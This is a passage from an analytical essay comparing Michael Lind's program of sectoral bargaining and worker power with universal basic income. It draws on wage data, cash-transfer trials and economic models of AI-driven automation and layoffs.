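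Lind would also require employers to provide health insurance, parental leave and paid vacations, with temporary subsidies for small businesses. He accepts that higher labor costs may raise prices. He told Schechtman that firms will sometimes buy labor-saving machines instead and keep prices down, which he regards as one of the good things about capitalism.

### Public jobs

It is less clear how far Lind supports a job guarantee. In American Affairs, he lists it only among policies that "might shift" bargaining power toward workers. He comes closest to proposing one himself in the essay on social insurance, where he says that people on welfare who can work should get "workfare" jobs from the government or private employers, perhaps in a few cases with a limited wage subsidy.

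Workfare and a job guarantee can affect wages in opposite ways. If anyone could get a public job at $15 an hour, private employers would struggle to hire at $12. Workfare that made people take whatever job the welfare office found would give them no such alternative, and private employers might gain a supply of cheap labor. An advocate of the guarantee, writing in American Compass, wants it to offer paid work and rejects "serf-style workfare". Lind sets no wage for his public jobs, so it is unclear whether they would strengthen workers' bargaining power or weaken it. He is sympathetic to a job guarantee but has not committed to one.

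### The evidence on wages

The Cato Institute's review questions whether there is a low-wage crisis to solve. Lind reports that over about 40 years earnings rose 63.2 percent at the 95th percentile, but only 15.1 percent in the middle of the distribution and 3.3 percent at the 10th percentile. The review says that he gives no source for these figures, and that earnings depend on hours as well as hourly pay. It also cites Census data showing that the share of families with inflation-adjusted incomes above $100,000 more than tripled between 1967 and 2023.

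First Things' *Want Stronger Families?* (2023) had already answered a similar criticism from another reviewer, who pointed to large gains in median income. It replied that Lind is concerned with wages, and that income figures that include government transfers cannot show that employers pay enough. The reply is fair, and family incomes can also rise because a second adult goes out to work. But Lind's own figures still mix pay with hours. They show that people near the bottom gained very little, but not how much of this was due to weaker bargaining.

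International comparisons give Lind stronger support. Kenworthy finds that, across rich democracies, unions and collective bargaining largely explain whether pay has kept up with economic growth. Countries with strong unions also differ from the United States in other ways, so this does not prove that stronger unions would have the same effect on American pay. Lind's alternative would also start from very low union membership. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, about 10 percent of American workers belonged to a union in 2025, down from about a third at the postwar peak. In the private sector, only about 6 percent did.

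Lind's case for tight labor markets has had better evidence since 2020. In *The Unexpected Compression* (2023), the economists David Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew found that wages grew fastest for low-paid workers, enough to reverse at least a quarter of the rise in wage inequality since 1980. Wages rose especially fast for young workers without degrees, who were also changing jobs at high rates.

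These workers got raises mainly because employers competed for them, while union membership stayed low. That supports Lind's claim that scarcity raises pay, but it also suggests that workers can gain a good deal without the organizations he considers essential. Supporters of UBI can cite some of the evidence too, because Congress funded relief payments and larger unemployment benefits for part of this period, which may have helped some people hold out for better jobs. Workers can also easily lose these gains when hiring slows, whereas a contract would preserve them until it expired.

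The evidence that immigration lowers wages is weaker than Lind suggests. A National Academy of Sciences review, which the Cato Institute quotes, found very little effect on the wages of native-born workers overall. Any losses were most likely among earlier immigrants and Americans who had not finished high school. Both groups belong to the working class Lind wants to help, but they are a small part of it. The Cato Institute also criticizes Lind for relying on a 1988 government study of cases in which illegal immigration hurt American workers.

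Lind thinks his opponents contradict themselves when they say that immigrants do not compete with natives and also that prices would rise without immigrants. The two claims can both be true, though, because if fewer people pick fruit, there is less fruit to sell, and its price can rise even if no native worker wanted the job.

The year 2025 was a rough test of his view. Economists at the Brookings Institution and the American Enterprise Institute estimated that net migration to the United States fell sharply that year, to around zero or below. Yet pay grew more slowly for the lowest-paid quarter of workers than for the highest-paid, according to the Atlanta Federal Reserve's wage tracker. Employers were hiring less, so wages might have grown even more slowly if more immigrants had come. But a smaller supply of workers does not produce a tight labor market when demand for them is also falling.

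Immigrants can also add to workers' bargaining power. Lind argues that immigration harms workers, using the example of Los Angeles cleaners, whose wages fell in the 1980s as immigrants took the jobs. McCartin points out that the same immigrants organized in the 1990s through the Justice for Janitors campaign and helped make the city a union stronghold.

### Why would the elite agree?

Lind dismisses UBI partly because he does not believe billionaires would let Congress tax them for it. They have at least as much reason to resist strong unions, which would take some of their profits and authority. Lind acknowledges this difficulty. He asked himself "you and whose army?" when Speer asked about the future of unions.

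Lind argues that ruling elites share power only when they fear revolt at home or rivals abroad. He told Sibarium that disorganized workers seldom frighten anyone, so he puts more weight on foreign rivalry, which he uses to explain the wartime origins of the postwar bargain. He suggests that Brazil and Mexico are still oligarchies partly because no major war forced their rulers to share power with ordinary people. Competition with China might have that effect on the United States, but in 2020 he called himself "very pessimistic".

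By 2023 Lind was also warning the elite about demagogues. He told Schechtman that low-paid workers with no representatives of their own will turn to outsiders such as Donald Trump, and that democracy will not survive an endless fight between oligarchs and demagogues. Quillette's reviewer is not persuaded that the system is so fragile, since socialists have been predicting the collapse of capitalism for almost two centuries and business has so far managed its crises.

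Even if elites became frightened, they might not choose Lind's remedy. By Lind's own account, Bismarck created social insurance to weaken the appeal of socialism, so fear led him to give workers benefits instead of power. Lind also concedes that South Korea under military rule built its industry at labor's expense. A threat strong enough to make American business accept sectoral bargaining might also make it accept a tax for UBI, which would leave employers' authority at work largely intact.

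Opposition would also come from people below the very top. Quillette's reviewer doubts that middle-class professionals would support a program that raised their own living costs, since they buy more than the working poor do and so gain more from low prices. Lind needs allies, and McCartin thinks he drives away the obvious ones by attacking today's unions as an arm of the Democratic Party. Lind cites American Compass polling in which workers said that the partisanship of unions put them off joining, which gives his criticism some support. But he does not explain who would build the nonpartisan unions he wants, or who would pay for them while they had few members.

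Lind's program has one practical advantage over a national UBI: parts of it can start small. He wants the government to include labor as a partner when it promotes new industries such as robotics and drones, before employers get used to running them without unions. Wage boards are even easier to start, because in a state with a suitable law, a governor can convene one for a single industry without asking Congress for a tax.

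## Cash, bargaining and the possibility that AI replaces workers

Lind says employers would respond to a UBI by paying less. Many UBI defenders expect them to pay more, because people with another source of income can turn down bad jobs. Several trials and simulations provide evidence on this disagreement. There is much less evidence on whether workers can still bargain when AI can do their jobs, which is a harder question for Lind.

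### The power to refuse a job

The philosopher Karl Widerquist argues in *Freedom as the Power to Say No* (2013) that people who can meet their basic needs only by working for someone else are effectively forced laborers, because they can change employers but cannot refuse them all. A UBI large enough to live on would give everyone an exit option, since they could refuse or leave a job and still meet their basic needs. The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, one of UBI's best-known academic supporters, expects it to strengthen workers' bargaining position "by multiplying exit options" (quoted in Howard and Mathur, *Basic Income, Labour Power, and the Exit Option*, 2025).

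Few people would have to quit for a UBI to give workers more bargaining power. If a cleaner can't pay next month's rent without her job, her employer can refuse her a raise and expect her back the next morning. If she could live on a UBI for a few months, the employer would have to consider the cost of replacing her. Workers could also live on the money during a strike, as Widerquist points out in *Basic Income as Power to the People*.

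American manufacturers noticed this too. The sociologist David Calnitsky writes in *Debating Basic Income* (2017) that when Congress was considering Nixon's guaranteed income, the National Association of Manufacturers asked it to exclude anyone directly involved in a labor dispute. If the manufacturers had seen the payment as a way to keep workers quiet, they would have had less reason to worry about strikers receiving it.

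Birnbaum and De Wispelaere (2021), in *Exit Strategy or Exit Trap?*, doubt that the exit option a UBI provides would help low-skilled workers much in a slack labor market, because employers can easily replace them. Routine jobs are also the cheapest to automate, and a UBI might make it more acceptable to dismiss the people who do them.

In *The Basic Income Illusion* (2018), the political theorists Alex Gourevitch and Lucas Stanczyk reject the idea that a generous UBI could replace labor organizing or serve as a step toward it. They argue that such a payment would cost so much that only a powerful movement could win it, and workers strong enough to do that would already have the power the UBI was supposed to give them. Lind is not a socialist, but he would put organizing first for much the same reason.

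In *Does Basic Income Assume a Can Opener?* (2018), Calnitsky welcomes their warning about cost but disagrees with their conclusion. He thinks supporters could start small, because even a modest unconditional payment would let people be slightly pickier about jobs, and a program that paid everyone would have a large constituency to defend and expand it. Such a constituency could plausibly defend the program, but expansion is less certain. Alaska has paid its residents a popular dividend since 1982, and it is still far too small to live on.

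### What people did with the money

Economists can test part of the disagreement about wages by comparing the EITC with a negative income tax. The EITC draws people into work, and when more of them compete for the same low-paid jobs, wages fall and employers capture some of the subsidy. In the simplest model, employers capture a share σ/(σ + *d*), where σ measures how strongly the supply of workers responds to pay and *d* measures how strongly employers' demand for workers responds. If the two are equal, employers get half. Under a negative income tax, some recipients work less, so employers have to pay more to attract staff.

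Rothstein (2009), in *Is the EITC Equivalent to an NIT?*, simulated a small expansion of the EITC and a negative income tax of similar size, both for families with children. He used data on American women in the early 1990s and estimated how much each dollar of spending would change their after-tax incomes:

| | EITC | Negative income tax |
|---|---|---|
| Women with children | +$1.07 | +$0.97 |
| Women without children | −$0.34 | +$0.42 |
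| Total | +$0.73 | +$1.39 |

Mothers gain more than a dollar under the EITC partly because they work more. Women without children lose because they compete for the same jobs at lower wages but get no credit. Employers gain 36 cents for each dollar the government spends on the EITC, but under the negative income tax they give up 55 cents to workers.

Rothstein assumed how strongly workers and employers would respond and left out the taxes needed to pay for either program. In a similar simulation for women, Watson (2020) found that employers captured less of the EITC, with wages falling by 28 cents and net earnings rising by 93 cents for each dollar spent. Both results support Lind's complaint that the credit subsidizes low-wage employers. But Rothstein's result for the negative income tax counts against Lind's claim that a UBI would do the same, since a tax-funded UBI can leave low earners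 with the same income as a negative income tax.

The wage gain depends on some people working less. Calnitsky reports that labor force participation in the Canadian town of Dauphin fell by 11 percentage points during a three-year guaranteed income experiment in the 1970s. Local businesses also raised the wages they offered, compared with businesses in other towns.

The OpenResearch trial of $1,000 a month was less encouraging. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported that the payment reduced labor market participation by about 2 percentage points and working time by about 1.3 hours a week. They found no improvement in the quality of recipients' jobs, though job quality should have improved if the money made people better able to hold out for good work.

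However, the trial could not show what would happen to wages if everyone had the money. Its recipients were a tiny fraction of the workers in Texas and Illinois, so employers had no reason to change what they offered. Dauphin is better evidence on that point, though it was one small town and its payments fell as people earned more. Both programs were temporary, and people may be reluctant to leave a job for money that will stop.

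Howard and Mathur found the same caution in much poorer places. They studied a pilot in Hyderabad, India, that gave about 1,400 people small monthly payments, worth roughly a quarter of household income, for 18 months. About 95 percent of participants stayed in the same employment. But the share of households working seven days a week fell from 55 to 46 percent, so some people used the money to take a day off from a job they could not afford to leave.

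### Bargaining against a machine

All of these trials took place in economies where employers still needed people. A simple model can show what changes when a machine can do the same work. It is an illustration, not a theory of Lind's. Suppose that

wage = *b* + *s* × (*v* − *b*)

Here *b* is the worker's fallback, the lowest hourly wage they would accept. The firm will pay at most *v*, the lower of the worker's value to the firm and the cost of a machine. The worker's bargaining share, *s*, determines how much of the gap between *b* and *v* they get.

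Take a worker with a fallback of $10 whose work is worth $30 an hour to the firm:

| Situation | Wage if *s* = 0.5 | Wage if *s* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| No machine can do the job | $20.00 | $26.00 |
| A machine costs $14 | $12.00 | $13.20 |
| A machine costs $14, plus a $5 charge for replacing a worker | $14.50 | $17.20 |
| AI raises the worker's value to $40 but cannot do the job alone | $25.00 | $34.00 |
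| A machine costs less than $10 | No bargain | No bargain |

A stronger union raises pay by $6 an hour when there is no machine, but by only $1.20 when there is one, because the firm will never pay more than $14. Once the machine costs less than $10, the firm will not pay any wage the worker would accept.

Cash can affect wages by raising a worker's fallback, *b*. If *b* rises from $10 to $12, a worker with a half share who competes with the $14 machine gets $13 instead of $12. But a machine costing $11 would now replace a worker who would have kept the job at $10.50. A UBI worth $2 an hour would not necessarily raise the fallback by $2, because people would receive it whether or not they worked. It would raise the fallback only to the extent that it made them feel able to wait for something better.

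The fourth case is the most favorable to Lind. The economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker* (2026), call technologies "pro-worker" if they make human skills and expertise more valuable. Such a tool leaves more money to bargain over, and workers with a large bargaining share get most of it.

The model treats each job separately, so it understates unions' bargaining power in some workplaces. If AI can do the accounts but not the deliveries, drivers can still strike on behalf of the accountants. A union can also negotiate over the use of AI, for instance by demanding severance pay that makes replacing workers more expensive, as in the third case.

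Lind's own remarks on machinery concern easier cases. When he praised labor-saving machines to Schechtman in 2023, he meant those that firms buy because labor has become expensive. Such machines are good for workers who can find other well-paid jobs. He did not say the same of an AI that could also do those other jobs.

### AI and jobs in 2026

Data on young workers suggest that AI has reduced hiring in some occupations, but they do not show the general loss of work that the technologists predict. In August 2026, the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement. The 19 percent is a gap between groups, not the share of young workers who lost jobs. Jacobin's *The Bosses’ Oldest Dream* (2026) treats an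 earlier figure from Stanford payroll data, a 16 percent fall, as hard evidence that AI is destroying jobs.

The Banque de France reported in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring there also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that a weak economy or some other cause contributed.

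The French pattern would be awkward for unions. If firms keep their existing staff but stop recruiting, a contract that protects those staff does not help graduates who cannot get an interview, and it could make firms more reluctant to hire. Sectoral bargaining would set graduates' pay but could not make firms hire them.

Employment figures can also fail to show a loss of bargaining power. In the model above, the $14 machine cuts the wage from $20 to $12 while the worker stays employed. Jacobin's *AI Isn’t Coming for Our Jobs. It’s Coming for Our Wages* (2026) argues for organizing workers around AI on these grounds. According to the article, AI may create more jobs than it destroys in the short term, but employers will use it to de-skill work and suppress wages unless workers gain control over it. Merchant, in *The real AI jobs apocalypse* (2026), likewise thinks AI has so far made many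 more workers miserable than it has replaced.

Organizers can take some encouragement from the decades of Lind's truce between the classes. American productivity grew by about 3 percent a year from 1947 to 1973, and most people's wages rose rapidly. Baker (2026), in *On the Money*, attributes the wage growth to institutions that shared the gains. But the machines of that period still took many people to operate, and workers could shut a plant by walking out.

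In *Who Should Own the Robots?*, published in The New Republic, Paolo Natali argues that AI makes organizing both more necessary and harder. He worries that employers will eliminate roles before the people in them see themselves as a class. Software engineers, an early example, seldom thought of themselves as labor. One told a friend of Natali's, apparently with pride, that his new job was being "an AI manager". Natali concludes that displaced workers should own the machines that replace them, because he thinks a check cannot restore the identity that came with the work. It is not obvious that owning shares would restore it either.

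Some writers on the pro-labor left have become more worried that AI will eliminate jobs. Kuttner (2026), in *What Will Everyone Do for a Living?*, says he was at first somewhat skeptical that it would take many. Then he called his phone company, and the AI understood him but the human agent did not. After that, he expected call centers to disappear within a few years, along with much other service work.

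### The layoff trap

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show why competing firms may keep replacing workers until they run out of customers. Each firm keeps all the savings from replacing a worker, but the worker's lost spending hurts every firm in the market.

Suppose ten identical firms pay workers $30 for a task that AI can do for $9. The paper assumes, for illustration, that displaced workers recover 30 percent of their lost income from other sources and that workers spend half of their income on these firms' products. Replacing one worker then saves a firm $21 but reduces the ten firms' combined sales by $10.50. The firm that replaces the worker loses only a tenth of those sales, or $1.05.

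Installing AI also costs money, and each further task is harder to automate than the last. A firm acting alone automates until the next task would cost $19.95, whereas firms acting together would stop at $10.50. Each firm gains by automating regardless of what the others do, so they all automate too much, leaving both their owners and their workers worse off.

A UBI does not change this decision. It gives people more to spend, but the firm receives its share of that spending whether or not it automates, so replacing the worker is still worth up to $19.95. The payment raises living standards without slowing the layoffs. It might encourage them a little if higher sales attracted more firms and each then bore a smaller share of the lost spending. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas caution against judging every kind of UBI by this result. Wage insurance for displaced workers has a different effect because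 it directly replaces the spending lost to layoffs.

Bargaining does slightly better. If workers won severance pay worth $5 for each task, the gap between what a firm would do alone and what all the firms would choose together would shrink from $9.45 to $7.20. Some of the gap would remain because a union can't make its employer account for lost sales at other companies. Of the policies the paper considers, only a tax of $9.45 on each automated task would close the gap completely in the model.

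The basic result depends on two strong assumptions, that owners spend none of their profits on the products in question and that AI makes production cheaper without increasing it. The paper relaxes both and still finds too much automation in most cases, but it does not model a government or central bank that supports overall spending. The Economic Policy Institute, a labor-oriented think tank, argues that new jobs elsewhere can more than make up for those lost to technology as long as policy maintains demand.

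The paper also considers whether falling wages would solve the problem, since employers have less reason to replace cheaper workers. They might, but only once pay had fallen almost to the cost of the machine. Workers would then keep their jobs but have very little to spend.

### Supporting people without jobs

If wages fell that far, many people would need another source of income. Bruenig thinks that existing kinds of welfare program could provide it. He points out that Americans already move from employment to joblessness more than 60 million times a year, and that generous unemployment benefits can make those moves fairly painless. Child allowances, education and health care that do not depend on having a job would meet most of the remaining need. He sees no need for new policies designed around AI, and he thinks that more productive technology makes the old ones easier to afford.

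This is closer to Lind's position than to Yang's, since Lind also favors universal services and social insurance. Voters may also prefer it. Bruenig cites a 2026 poll by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic firm, in which 54 percent of Americans wanted the government to respond to AI unemployment by creating good jobs and 17 percent favored direct income support.

However, unemployment insurance in the United States generally requires recent earnings, so it excludes graduates who cannot find a first job, the group for which the evidence of harm from AI is strongest. Benefits also run out, usually within about six months. A version that covered people with no work history and lasted as long as the shortage of jobs would be much like a basic income for the unemployed.

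It would also lose much of the link to work that Lind values. His case for contributions assumes that most people can make some, and that a society needs to encourage them to. The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* argues instead that in a highly automated economy, the less human labor is worth, the less reason there is to worry that benefits will discourage it. People might still think that everyone owes the community some effort, but paid work would be a poor way to measure it.

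### A dividend alongside bargaining

A country can have both strong unions and a cash dividend, and the labor law scholar Brishen Rogers favors combining them. *Jobs, basic income, and the future of the techno-market economy* (2017) quotes his description of a social democratic program in which basic income comes with better public services and a new system of collective bargaining. Without these, he warns, basic income "could do more harm than good". Van Parijs and Vanderborght note in *Ethically Justifiable, Economically Sustainable, Politically Achievable?* that he also accepts that a UBI may become necessary in the long run.

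The Hyderabad pilot comes closest to testing how cash affects organizing, because it provided community organizers as well as cash. In November 2023, garbage collectors from the pilot neighborhoods formed a collective and demanded insurance, identity cards and a fixed monthly fee from households. Howard and Mathur think the organizers were essential and the money probably helped by building trust in them. The cash evidently did not stop people from organizing, but without a randomized comparison group, it is unclear whether the organizers would have succeeded without it.

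Cash could still weaken a union in other ways. Calnitsky concedes that it would make people less dependent on their union as well as their employer, and that they might bargain alone or leave. But it would also leave fewer people desperate, and desperate people make the best strikebreakers. He thinks the overall effect on solidarity is uncertain.

The two policies also cover different risks. Bargaining matters most when AI makes workers more productive but cannot replace them, while a dividend would still pay people whom no firm wanted to hire. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, argues that governments have reason to act before they know whether AI will hollow out jobs, change them gradually or create new ones, and combining the two policies would be useful in every case. A tax on automation would raise the cost of replacing workers, which in the wage model also raises pay. It could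 fund only part of the dividend, because the more automation it prevented, the less it would collect.

Lind would probably object that even a well-funded dividend pays people for nothing. Van Parijs extends Paine's answer about a natural inheritance and, according to BIEN, thinks everyone also has an equal claim to what earlier generations built and invented. On that view, an employer could not justify cutting wages by pointing to the dividend, because wages pay people for their own work.

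In practice, employers might try, so the rules would have to provide the payment on top of social insurance and let workers keep it during a strike. If it stopped when they walked out, as the manufacturers wanted in 1970, it would be very close to the bribe that Lind describes.
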